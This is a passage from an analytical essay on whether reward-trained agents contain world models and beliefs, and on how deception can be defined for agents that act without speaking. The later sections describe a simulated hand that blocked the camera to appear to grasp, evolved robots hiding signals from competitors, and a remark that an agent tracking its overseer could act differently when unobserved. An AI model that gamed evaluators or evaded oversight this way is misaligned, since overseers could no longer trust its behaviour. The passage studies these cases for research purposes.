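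V-JEPA is the opposite of the fraudster, since it has expectations about hidden objects but doesn't act on them. If those expectations form a map in Ramsey's sense, the model has no actions to guide with it. In June 2025, Meta's researchers trained a successor, V-JEPA 2, on a few dozen hours of robot recordings and used its predictions to choose a robot arm's movements. Such an arm could, in principle, reach behind a box because the model predicted that a cup was there. Its engineers would know which component made the prediction, whereas with a policy trained only by reward, they would first have to find out whether there was a prediction at all.

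## World models found inside trained policies

There are two ways to look for a world model in a policy trained only by reward. One is to show from the outside that the policy could not choose as well as it does without certain information. The other is to read the network's activations with a probe and change them to see what the agent does.

Researchers have made progress with both methods, but mostly on different questions. The main result from outside the policy concerns how the world changes, for example whether packages stay put when nobody can see them. In Armstrong's terms, that is a rule for extending a map. Researchers usually use a probe to look for an entry on the map, which is a fact about one moment, such as which screen hides the package now.

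### A proof from competence

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must have a model of the world if it performs well enough on a wide enough range of multi-step tasks. Brooks had argued that a robot doesn't need a central model because it can always look at the world again.

The agent in their proof is goal-conditioned, which means that it chooses each action based on a goal and a record of what has happened so far. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state immediately, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

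The failure rate, δ, measures an agent's competence relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time. The proof assumes that the agent meets this standard for goals up to depth *n*. It makes no assumption about how engineers built or trained the agent, and unlike Savage's theorem it doesn't require consistent preferences.

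The environment must be simple, however. It has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the chances of each outcome never change. The agent also observes the whole state.

The proof recovers a set of transition probabilities from such an agent. Each is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Together, they are enough to simulate the environment, so they make up a world model.

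### Wagers that reveal a probability

Suppose a more versatile warehouse robot accepts goals, and its gripper picks up a package in 70% of attempts. To find out whether the policy contains this number, an engineer sets a goal that the robot can meet in either of two ways. The robot will make ten attempts, putting the package back after each success. With its first move, it turns left to commit to succeeding at most six times, or right to commit to succeeding more than six times. After that, it can only keep trying, so its chance of meeting the goal depends on which way it turned.

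The chance of more than six successes is about 0.65, so a perfect robot turns right. When the engineer raises the threshold to seven, the chance of exceeding it is 0.38, so the robot turns left. It switches at seven out of ten, which gives an estimate of 0.7.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because at both thresholds the worse alternative succeeds much less than 90% as often as the better one. If the failure rate were 0.5, the robot could turn either way at six and at seven, so its first left turn might come at six, seven or eight, and the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. More attempts would narrow the range.

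By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the engineer can recover the whole set of probabilities. Richens and colleagues proved that for an agent that never chooses at random, the error in each is at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where *P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate. For *P* = 0.5, *n* = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is the square root of 0.5 / 45, or about 0.11. The estimate would therefore lie between about 0.39 and 0.61.

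Even a poor agent must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. For example, with a failure rate of 0.9 and a depth of 451, the denominator is again 45 and the bound is the same. But the bound is weak for rare events. If a package has a 1% chance of slipping and breaking, the bound with the original figures is about 0.02, twice the probability. A robot could be highly competent by this standard and still contain no useful information about accidents, the events an overseer may care about most.

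Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, varying the length of the records. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals, and the researchers recovered more accurate probabilities from these agents. The average error fell in proportion to 1/√*n*, much as the bound does.

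Every agent in the experiment failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The method worked anyway because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging, since any real robot will have goals it can't achieve, but the experiment's environment had only 20 states, far fewer than even a small warehouse would have.

### Short-sighted agents and single jobs

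An agent whose goals all concern the next step does not need a world model. If a robot only has to get a package into its gripper with its next movement, it needs to know which movement is most likely to work, but not whether that movement works nine times in ten or one time in ten. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover even rough transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is perfect only at such goals. This result is compatible with Brooks's approach in tasks like swerving round a chair.

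The theorem doesn't apply to the original warehouse robot either, because that robot has only one goal. The proof needs about *n* different wagers to recover a single probability, though it doesn't need competence at every possible goal. A robot that only fetches packages never has to choose between "at most six" and "more than six", and it may have learned nothing in training about how often its gripper works.

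Davidson and Stich also thought that range matters to belief. The theorem gives a separate reason to care about an agent's range, because an agent with many goals needs information that an agent with one goal doesn't need.

### Hidden states and random choices

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to environments they can't fully observe.

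The engineer learns less from a randomised agent. She has to find out which side it favours at each threshold, and she learns nothing if its failure rate can be as high as 0.5. An agent that tossed a coin over every wager would meet that standard, because it would win half of them, which is always at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices would not depend on the gripper at all. Below 0.5, Cifuentes's method still works, but with a larger error. For *P* = 0.5, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, his bound is about 0.19 instead of 0.11.

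He also showed that simpler wagers are enough for agents that don't randomise. The engineer can offer a choice between one success and a run of consecutive failures. If the true chance of success is 0.2, a perfect agent prefers seven failures in a row (a chance of 0.21) to one success, but prefers one success to eight failures in a row (0.17). From those two choices, the engineer can infer that the chance of success is between about 0.19 and 0.20.

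The extension to hidden states shows less than one might hope about packages behind screens. Cifuentes's proof works because a robot moving at random will eventually reach the shelf and close its gripper as many times as the wager requires. It could do this blindfolded, and only its first move, when it chooses a side, depends on information about the world. Cifuentes calls the result "somewhat counterintuitive", since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. He adds that the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so, because the goals concern the actual state of the world, and that the result might fail if agents had to hurry. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it could achieve them perfectly without any information about the underlying world.

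An agent that was good only at these wagers would therefore contain accurate information about how the world changes, but might never keep track of where anything is. It could contain the rule that a package behind a screen tends to stay there without registering that this package is behind screen A. Richens and colleagues had written that it was unclear what an agent must learn about hidden facts to be equally flexible when it can't see everything, and the extension doesn't answer that question.

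### Containing a model without using it

Imagine a cabinet of 50 small networks, each trained on a single bet about the gripper. A dial selects which network controls the robot. Each network has learned only whether to turn left or right before the attempts begin. Together, their choices show how often the gripper works, so the cabinet satisfies the theorem for that probability. But none of the networks predicts anything, and nothing in the cabinet combines their choices.

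Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They claim that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with one, and make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Someone who thinks belief is a pattern in behaviour may not mind this limit, since the cabinet chooses as if it had an estimate of the gripper's reliability. A representationalist would want to find a state that stands for the estimate and guides more than one choice.

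The method also recovers how the world works, which may differ from how the agent expects it to work. Suppose the versatile robot was trained in a simulation where the gripper succeeded 90% of the time. In the warehouse, it will keep turning right until the threshold reaches nine out of ten. At a threshold of eight, it chooses an option with a 0.15 chance of success over one with a 0.85 chance. Its failure rate is then at least 0.82, and the bound for a competent agent no longer applies.

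The switch at nine does seem to reveal the robot's own estimate. Richens and colleagues show that we can conclude this if we assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, rather than in the real world. The same procedure then recovers that model with the same error bound. But the new assumption presupposes that the agent has a model, so it can't help prove that it has one. An overseer looking for a robot's mistakes needs this second version, because the first covers only agents that are mostly right.

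The overseer also needs to know the agent's failure rate before she can rely on the recovered model. This rate is defined relative to the best possible agent. For a wager on the gripper, nobody can work out how well the best possible agent would do without knowing how often the gripper succeeds. Richens and colleagues hope that overseers could extract models from agents that know more about their environment than the overseers do. But if the overseer doesn't know how often the gripper succeeds, she needs some other reason to think the agent competent.

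### When a probe has found something

Researchers can use a probe to look for a particular record inside an agent, however often the agent fails. But the probe may succeed for reasons unrelated to how the agent works. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposed a definition intended to exclude such cases.

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, and the model is the robot's position on a floor plan. A network contains this model if a simple function of its activations gives the same position as one would get by looking at the room and marking the plan. In symbols,

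$$g(z) = \varphi(w)$$

where *w* is the state of the world, φ simplifies it to a point on the plan, *z* is the network's activations when the world is in that state, and *g* is the probe. Both functions have to be simple, so that the probe can't do all the work itself. In practice the two sides need to match only approximately.

Li and colleagues use "world model" in a different sense from Richens and colleagues, one that covers the present state of the world but leaves out the effects of actions. They also require something inside the network, whereas Richens and colleagues look only at choices. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, but Li and colleagues think it would be unhelpful to say it had a model of the game.

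They add three conditions, which an engineer could check in the warehouse robot after a probe has predicted the package's screen correctly.

The model must be *learned*, meaning that an equally simple probe could not read it from the network's input. The robot's current camera image doesn't show the hidden package, but if the network receives the last hundred images, one of them might show the package disappearing. A fair comparison would then give the input probe all hundred images. Li and colleagues point out that a series of partial readings often contains the full state of a system even when no single reading does.

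The world model must also be *emergent*, meaning that no simple function could read it from the output. When the robot is already driving towards A, the location can be read from its wheel commands, so finding it in the activations with a probe is unsurprising. A better test is to run the probe while the robot is doing other work.

Finally, the model should be *causal*, meaning that the robot's behavior depends on it. The location might be stored in one half of the activations while the later layers use only the other half. The probe would then be right every time, even though removing the stored location would not change the robot's behavior. A network has so many activations that some simple combination of them may well match a fact the network never uses. The engineer therefore also needs to intervene on the activations and check whether the behavior changes.

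A causal record need not control everything the agent does. The network trained on Othello moves has an internal record of the board, but Li and colleagues note that it also relies on brittle rules of thumb. The warehouse robot might likewise use its record of the package on most trips and ignore it on others.

### Networks that learned only to predict reward

Experiments on how animals learn provide a clear case of information that a probe can find in a network but that the network may not need. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (2023), Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues trained networks on a task that other researchers had given to mice. An odour was usually followed 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later by a reward, a drop of liquid. In one version, 10% of trials had no reward. Nothing marked those trials, so the longer the wait, the more likely it was that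 no reward was coming. If none has come by the time it would have arrived in half of the rewarded trials, the chance that one is still coming has fallen from 0.9 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82.

The networks had a memory but were not trained to work out such chances. Hennig and colleagues trained them to predict only the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. They then compared the networks' activations with the belief state over the task's 25 hidden states, calculated with the engineers' formula. In networks with 50 units, a linear probe accounted for 61% of the variation in the belief state in the version of the task where every trial ended in a reward, and 67% in the other version. Before training, the figures were 38% and 41%.

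The improvement shows that a network trained to predict reward can come to carry information about hidden states without being trained to record it. But the untrained networks already carried quite a lot of this information, because a randomly connected network with a memory keeps traces of recent signals, and a probe can learn to combine them. An engineer who saw only the 41% might have concluded that the network estimated hidden states, when it had not yet learned anything.

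Some small networks, with only two units, predicted reward about as well as the full belief state would allow, but their activations resembled that state much less. They had learned a shorter summary of the past that was enough to predict reward. Good performance on a task with hidden states therefore doesn't show that an agent tracks all of them.

Hennig and colleagues found that they could distinguish trained from untrained networks better by how the networks' activity changed over time than by using a probe. If a network tracks the task, its activity should take longer to settle after an odour, when a reward may still be coming, than after a reward. Every trained 50-unit network showed this pattern in both versions of the task, and the pattern held for trained networks of other sizes but not for untrained ones. This test gives some evidence about how the networks work, though they only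 made predictions and did not choose actions.

In 2023, Erik Wijmans and colleagues reported finding maps in the memories of blind navigation agents. Because these agents receive no images, a probe that finds a map in their memory can't be reading it from the current view. Li and colleagues cite the paper as a case in which agents trained without an explicit world model seem to have developed an inner representation of their surroundings, and they compare such maps to the mental models of animals.

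### A Sokoban player's plans

The most thorough study of a policy that acts concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network trained by reward to solve puzzles with four boxes on an 8 × 8 grid. The network had a memory laid out like the board and carried out three rounds of computation before each move, but it had no component for predicting the results of its moves.

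Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if either ever happened. A probe given only the 32 activations for that square did far better than one given the corresponding part of the board. The activations therefore held information that was not simply present in the input, and this information covered more than a single move, since the predictions concerned moves many steps ahead.

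Across the whole board, the probes' answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the examples the researchers examined, these routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the network started on an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' answers matched what it later did more closely. This would be hard to explain if the network had stored a fixed response to each board.

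They then tested whether the agent used these plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. At each step, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. They also added a pattern for the direction that led onto the longer route, until the agent moved that way. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the longer route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size. The table gives the percentage of successes over 200 levels of each type.

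| Layer changed | Agent walks the longer route | Same, random pattern | Agent pushes a box by the longer route | Same, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random patterns succeeded surprisingly often in most cases, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. But the probes' patterns did much better, especially in the third layer. After the changes, the probes also decoded a new plan along the longer route, so the agent seems to have taken that route because its plan had changed.

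This is good evidence that an agent without words can form a plan and act on it. It is less clear whether it is evidence of belief, because a plan, in Millikan's terms, is more like a shopping list than an inventory. The network also seems to predict consequences, since it gives up routes that would not work, but Bush and colleagues did not change a prediction while leaving the plan alone. The agent could also see the whole board and never had to remember where a box was, so the study cannot show whether it would have kept track of one behind a screen.

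### Editing a model's predictions

Recent experiments have come closer to changing what a network represents as true, but in models that predict and do not act. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a network to predict the motion of two discs that collide in a box. They tested whether a single change to its 192 internal numbers could make it predict a different future and keep predicting it. The change was meant to give those numbers the values they would have had if one disc had been moving at a different speed in one direction. They then had the network predict the next 12 steps without further observations.

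The edit worked for changes of speed within a limited range. A combination of only four activation patterns was enough to start the intended future, and the network continued it without further edits. The effect soon spread from those patterns to the rest of the network's internal state. This is a stricter test than checking whether an edit changes the next output, because the network must also produce the later consequences of the change, such as a faster disc hitting the other one sooner, as it should.

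The same method failed for changes of position, because the edits did not pass the tests for altering only what the researchers intended. An overseer of the warehouse robot would want to edit facts about position. The network had also trained on examples of altered motion, which may have made its internal state easier to change than that of an ordinary policy. According to Liu and Chen, Zhang found in 2026 that in two world models trained for reinforcement learning, a probe could read the state of a game and shifts derived from the probe could alter the models' predictions. That is closer to a robot's situation, though it does not show that such shifts can alter actions.

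Networks can keep separate records of several other agents too. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on symbols that simple automata sent to one another, with no human language. Each automaton had a hidden memory that affected what it sent next. A linear probe recovered the correct probabilities for each automaton's memory, explaining at least 99.2% of their variation. When the researchers replaced the record for one automaton with a record from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct predictions for the new record. Such replacements worked less well for some other sets of automata.

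In one of the experiments, separate records for five automata require 40 dimensions, while a single record of every combination could require 59,048. This saving depends on observing every automaton's symbols. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one automaton's symbols in another experiment, the correct probabilities could no longer be tracked separately for each automaton, and the number of dimensions required rose from 8 to about 22. A robot that could watch both its overseer and a co-worker might therefore keep a record of each that an engineer could read separately. If it saw only the co-worker, it might mix the two in a single record.

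The automata had memories but no beliefs, so a network that tracked them was not attributing beliefs to anyone. It did not even need the modest concept of a mental state that Roskies considered. Still, a record of whether the overseer is watching would be enough for a robot to behave differently when she is not.

### Does an intervention assume what it should prove?

Richens and colleagues doubt that interventions can establish that an agent has a world model. To show that a record is causal, a researcher edits it and checks that the agent acts sensibly, as if the world had changed. Richens and Tom Everitt had already proved that an agent that adapts well to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Richens and colleagues therefore argue that assuming the agent will adapt sensibly to edits is close to assuming that it has such a model, so the reasoning risks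 being circular.

The objection would succeed if Bush and colleagues had assumed that the agent responds sensibly to edits, but they tested this. They edited the plan and counted how often the agent took the longer route, when it could have ignored the edit or become stuck. Richens and colleagues defend their own proof in a similar way. They say that competence at long goals implies a world model, but that it is better to start from competence than to assume the model, because we can measure competence.

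Their worry is stronger when a researcher draws conclusions about edits she hasn't tried. Suppose an engineer changes the warehouse robot's record from A to B on 20 trips, and the robot drives to B every time. This shows that the record can control where it drives. If she concludes that the robot has a general model of where things are, she is assuming that it would respond as sensibly to edits she hasn't made, such as one that puts the package on a moving cart. The 20 trips don't establish that, but she could support it by trying some of those edits.

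Failed edits are hard to interpret for another reason. If the robot stops when she changes the record, it may not use the record, or the edit may have produced a pattern of activation that the network has never had and can't process. Random patterns of the same size help separate these possibilities, as they did in Sokoban. She can also copy the record from a trip on which the package actually went behind B, much as Ehrlich and colleagues copied records between sequences, so that at least this part of the network's state has occurred before.

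## Honesty and deception in agents that make no statements

An engineer who can read the warehouse robot's record of the package can compare it with what the robot's lamps indicate. Most robots have no such lamps but can still give a false impression, because people draw conclusions from where a robot goes and how it holds its gripper. If the robot parks in front of screen A, its overseer may conclude that the package is there.

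An honest report matches what the agent believes. An agent that asserts nothing cannot lie, but people also deceive without words, for example by leaving a light on in an empty house. So honesty in a speechless agent has to mean not deceiving through its actions.

Suppose the package is behind B, the robot parks at A, and the overseer wrongly concludes that the package is behind A. The robot may have lost track of the package, in which case it is mistaken. It may have registered the package at B but parked at A because the charger is there. Its position is then misleading, but it did not park there because of what she would conclude. Parking at A looks like deception only in a third case, where the robot parked there because it earned more reward in training when she looked for the package in the wrong place.

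An observer can also misjudge an agent that hides nothing. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed 69 people partial routes across a map, warned them that an agent might hide its destination, and asked where each agent was going. Some agents chose moves that kept several destinations plausible, while another took the best route to its goal. Early on, participants tended to rate some wrong destination as more likely than the right one even for the agent that took the best route, perhaps because they expected to be deceived.

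### Ward and colleagues' definition

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition that covers actions as well as statements in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
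3. S does not believe φ.

Ward and colleagues define belief by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it had observed that φ is false. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule call this "acceptance" (*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, 2026) to make clear that it involves no claim about the agent's mind.

An engineer could test the warehouse robot for acceptance by making the screens transparent. If the robot drives to A when it sees the package at A and to B when it sees the package at B, its choice depends on where the package is. If it then drives to A when the screens are opaque, it accepts that the package is behind A. But if it fetches red and blue packages in exactly the same way, it has no identifiable belief about their colour under this definition, even though a probe might find the colour in its activations.

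Acceptance does not depend on how confident an agent is. The robot that goes right only because it values packages there nine times as much would still go right if it saw the package on the right, and would go left if it saw it on the left. It therefore accepts that the package is on the right, just as a confident robot would.

Intention is also defined by behaviour. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing its policy over some alternative. To test this, we suppose the outcome will happen whatever the agent does, and ask whether the alternative would then suit the agent at least as well. These tests concern how an agent would adapt to a changed situation. A network with frozen weights may not adapt at all, so an engineer may have to retrain it to apply them.

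### The war game

Ward and colleagues state their definition for causal games, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows. A chance variable, *X*, is a fact that no agent chooses. A decision variable, *D*, is an agent's choice, and a utility variable, *U*, is what an agent gains. The arrows show which variables affect which others and what each agent can observe before it chooses.

In the war game, a signaller S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. S observes its own type, *X*, but the target T does not. S then chooses *D*<sup>S</sup>, to defend or retreat. T sees this choice and chooses *D*<sup>T</sup>, to attack or not. T gains 1 if it attacks a weak S or leaves a strong one alone, and otherwise nothing. S gains 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for the action that suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. S's gains are therefore:

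| S's type and action | T attacks | T does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 1 | 3 |
| Strong, retreats | 0 | 2 |
| Weak, defends | 0 | 2 |
| Weak, retreats | 1 | 3 |

Suppose S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. Neither can do better by changing only its own policy. A weak S gets 2 by defending but would get 1 by retreating, because T would attack. When T sees S defend, not attacking is the right choice 90% of the time.

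In a game where S is weak, it would retreat if T were certain not to attack, because retreating would then earn it 3 and defending only 2. S therefore defends in order to prevent an attack, which means it intentionally causes T's decision not to attack. T would have made the same decision if it had observed that S was strong, and would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak, so T falsely believes that S is strong. S has observed its own weakness, so it does not believe that it is strong. All three conditions for deception hold, so S deceives T.

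T has arguably made no error. S defends whatever its type, so T learns nothing from seeing it defend and can correctly go on giving a probability of 0.9 to S's being strong. T would have made the same choice with no signal. Under the definition, T still has a false belief because it acts as though it were certain that S is strong. S stops T from learning the truth, so it maintains a false belief instead of creating one. Liu and colleagues report that psychologists broadly agree that this is deception too.

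The condition about S's own belief does not distinguish an S that observes its type from one that cannot; only the intention test does. The uninformed S still does best to defend, and T is still wrong in one game out of ten. Because this S would defend whatever its type, it has no identifiable belief that it is strong, so by this standard it still does not believe the false proposition. If T were certain not to attack, the uninformed S would still defend, for an average gain of 2.9 against 2.1 for retreating. It therefore does not defend in order to prevent an attack, so it does not deceive.

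Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train signallers that do not deceive. One method trains S as if its action could not influence T, and in the war game S then learns to retreat when weak. The method fails in a second game, where T has to guess a number that only S can see. S usually does best to help T guess correctly, but in one round in ten it gains more if T makes a particular wrong guess. S can gain only by influencing T's guess, so it learns nothing when trained as if it had no influence. Another method, called shielding, checks a new policy in every possible situation and rejects it if it ever deceives. Shielding worked in both games, but it requires knowing whether φ is true, and the warehouse overseer may not know where the package is.

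### The hand in front of the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots on human judgements. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A separate network, the reward predictor, learned to assign rewards that would explain these choices. If *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are the total predicted rewards for the two clips, the method takes the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to be

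$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

The policy then learned to maximise the predicted reward.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The formula shows how this can happen. If people can't tell a real grasp from an apparent one, they choose each equally often, and the predictor learns to give both the same reward. If the hand achieves a real grasp in 30% of attempts and an apparent one in 90%, trying for the apparent grasp earns three times as much reward. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. That assumption doesn't correct for a bad camera angle, which favours the apparent grasp every time, because random answers favour neither kind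 of clip.

The people who judged the clips falsely believed that the hand was holding the object. They chose as they would have if it had been, and presumably would have chosen differently if they had seen the gap between the hand and the object. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges see depth, and reported that this addressed the problem.

It is unclear whether the hand believed it was holding anything. An engineer could test this by placing the object in its grip and seeing whether it acted differently. If the hand lifted the object when gripping it but stayed still when merely in front of it, then it had not accepted the false proposition that it was holding the object. If it behaved the same way in both cases, it would have no identifiable belief on the matter, and under the definition it would again count as not believing the false proposition. But if the hand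 tried to lift the object from its position in front of the camera, it would have been mistaken about the grasp, and so would not have deceived anyone.

Intention is the hardest condition to judge. The training process did respond to people's choices, since nothing would have steered it towards the apparent grasp if they had approved of every clip equally. But the trained policy may not have responded to people. Once the predictor had learned to reward that pose, the hand would have kept adopting it even if nobody had watched another clip. Like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, the policy may just have learned something that coincided with reward in training.

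Another experiment could separate these possibilities. The engineer would train a hand with the camera in many positions, giving the policy the camera's position each time, and then test it with the camera somewhere new. If the hand moved to block the new line of sight, it would be using information about what the person could see. If it always moved to the same pose, it would more likely have learned a pose than a way of influencing anyone.

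### Robots that competed for food

*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) describes an experiment that used simulated evolution instead of a human judge. Simulated robots searched a three-metre-square arena in groups of ten. Food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving over the paper underneath. It gained a point for each unit of time at the food and lost one for each at the poison, but only eight robots could feed at once. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. A controller with 33 connection weights set each robot's speed and light. The best 20% of the 1,000 robots in each generation became the parents of the next. This continued for 500 generations in each of 20 separate populations.

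At first the robots switched their lights on at random. As they evolved to stay near food, blue light became concentrated there, and robots that approached the light did better. Mitri and colleagues measured how much information the blue light gave about the food's direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. A robot would get about that much information if, for example, the food lay in the brightest quarter of its view 52% of the time and in each of the other quarters 16% of the time.

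Robots that lit up near food now attracted competitors, so selection favoured those that stayed dark there. The light came to give less information about where food was, but it always gave some. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. As the light became less informative, other robots followed it less, so a robot lost less by lighting up.

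*Robots evolve to deceive one another* (Yong, 2009) brought the result to a wider audience, but a robot that stays dark need not give anyone a false belief. Another robot may just keep searching. An experimenter could test whether the other robot treats darkness as a sign that there is no food by checking whether it avoids unlit red sources more often when it has seen blue light elsewhere.

*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier experiment that is closer to deception. When unrelated robots competed individually, they tended to light up far from food. In 17 of the 20 populations, robots were still attracted to blue light, so some were drawn the wrong way. These colonies found less food than colonies without lights. When each colony consisted of identical robots and the researchers selected whole colonies,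 useful signals evolved. Robots lit up near food in 12 populations and near poison in eight, and generally responded to the light accordingly. The robots were built the same way in both cases, but they gained by misleading one another only when they competed individually.

Following a light may have been a reflex that had nothing to do with food. An experimenter could test this by letting a robot find the food and then switching on a blue light elsewhere. If the robot stayed put, its response to the light would depend on whether it had found food. It would then make sense to say that a robot that followed a misleading light falsely accepted that there was food near it.

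The robots that lit up far from food had very little information about where the food was. An input in their controllers was set to 1 when they touched the food's paper, then shrank by 5% every 50 milliseconds. The input fell to 0.36 within a second and below 0.05 after three seconds. A robot some distance away could see red light but had almost no record of having found food. It did not act as though food were beside it, but perhaps only because it had no information either way. But a robot that stayed dark while feeding clearly responded to the food beneath it.

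No single robot could pass the intention test, because its weights never changed during its life, but populations did adapt over generations. Mitri and colleagues found that selection against lighting up near food tended to be stronger when other robots were more attracted to blue light, although the correlation was weak and statistically significant in only 11 of the 20 populations. Producing light did not itself reduce a robot's fitness, so if the others had ignored it, robots would have done equally well with their lights on or off. One could test whether the light's effect on others kept robots dark near food by breeding the final generation further with cameras that cannot detect blue. If the robots began to light up near food again, that effect had been keeping them dark.

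| Condition | Hand in front of the camera | Robots lit far from food (2007) | Robots dark near food (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionally causes the other's decision | Plausible for the training process, unknown for the trained policy | Plausible for the population, not for one robot | Plausible for the population, not for one robot |
| The other has a false belief | Yes | Probably, unless following light is a reflex | Probably not |
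| Does not believe the false proposition | Unknown | Yes, but perhaps only through ignorance | Yes |

An experiment could fill most of the gaps in this table, but it could not settle whether a population or a training process counts as an agent. Millikan's approach does not require an answer to that question. Under it, staying dark can have the function of keeping competitors away because earlier robots that stayed dark fed better, even though no robot intended anything.

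### Effect, cause and belief

For a follower of Davidson, the hand misled people but did not deceive them, because it had no beliefs to misrepresent, and the evolved robots could not even be deceived. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which is about language models, also ties deception to belief and says that an agent without beliefs "can't really mislead". But it favours an interpretationist view of belief, so its position does not rule out deception by agents that make no statements.

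Other researchers define deception without asking whether the system itself has beliefs. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts a system as deceptive if its signals, in words or actions, lead someone to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system. The hand easily meets this definition, but so might a robot whose battery gauge has stuck on "low", so that staff always charge it first. The staff are misled and the robot benefits, but the benefit does not explain why the gauge reads low. A functional account needs to consider the cause of the behaviour as well as its effect, as Ward and colleagues do with their intention condition.

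Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes a similar point about language models. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, but the fact that the denial misleads plays no part in producing it. Shkolnikov suggests comparing falsehoods that bring an advantage with those that don't.

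Suppose the warehouse robot earns a bonus for lighting lamp A. Over 100 trips with the package at B, it lights lamp A 40 times, and over 100 trips with the package at A, it lights lamp B three times. This suggests that the bonus is responsible, but a camera that tends to register packages too far to the left would produce the same figures. The engineer could move the bonus to lamp B and retrain the robot. If most of the errors then favoured B, the bonus had caused them. If they still favoured A, she should check the camera.

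Shkolnikov adds that even a mechanism that favours misleading people may have come from elsewhere, such as the training data or the instructions. Liu and colleagues, for instance, wrote the rules their agents used to hide their destinations. Starace and colleagues look for intent in an algorithm's design. This approach suits Liu's agents but not the hand, because nobody designed it to block the camera.

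### A faulty sensor or a reward for misleading

An overseer who recorded only effects would log the same incident whether the robot lit the wrong lamp because of a bad camera or because of a bonus, but the two causes need different remedies. If she mistook a camera fault for deception and penalised the robot for lighting lamp A, it might learn to light lamp B wherever the package was. If she mistook the effect of the bonus for a camera fault and installed a better camera, the robot would locate the package more accurately and might mislead her more reliably.

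Even strictly behavioural definitions tend to preserve this distinction. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of language-model agents that use software tools, makes no claim about what an agent intends. But it does not count an agent as deceptive for relying on a corrupted tool result it had no reason to distrust, and it counts silence as concealment only if the agent knew the omitted fact. Both rules depend on what information the agent had, which is much of what we usually want to know when we ask what it believed.

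The overseer could avoid the word "belief" and ask whether the lamp agrees with the information that guides the robot's other actions. If the robot lights lamp A and then drives to A to make a delivery, she should suspect the camera. If it drives to B instead, she should look at the rewards. This test doesn't work for a robot whose only job is to light the lamps, because nothing else it does depends on the package. She would then have to look for a record inside the network, or train the robot to answer questions about the package, which would give it a new set of rewards to respond to.

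## Getting an agent to report what it represents

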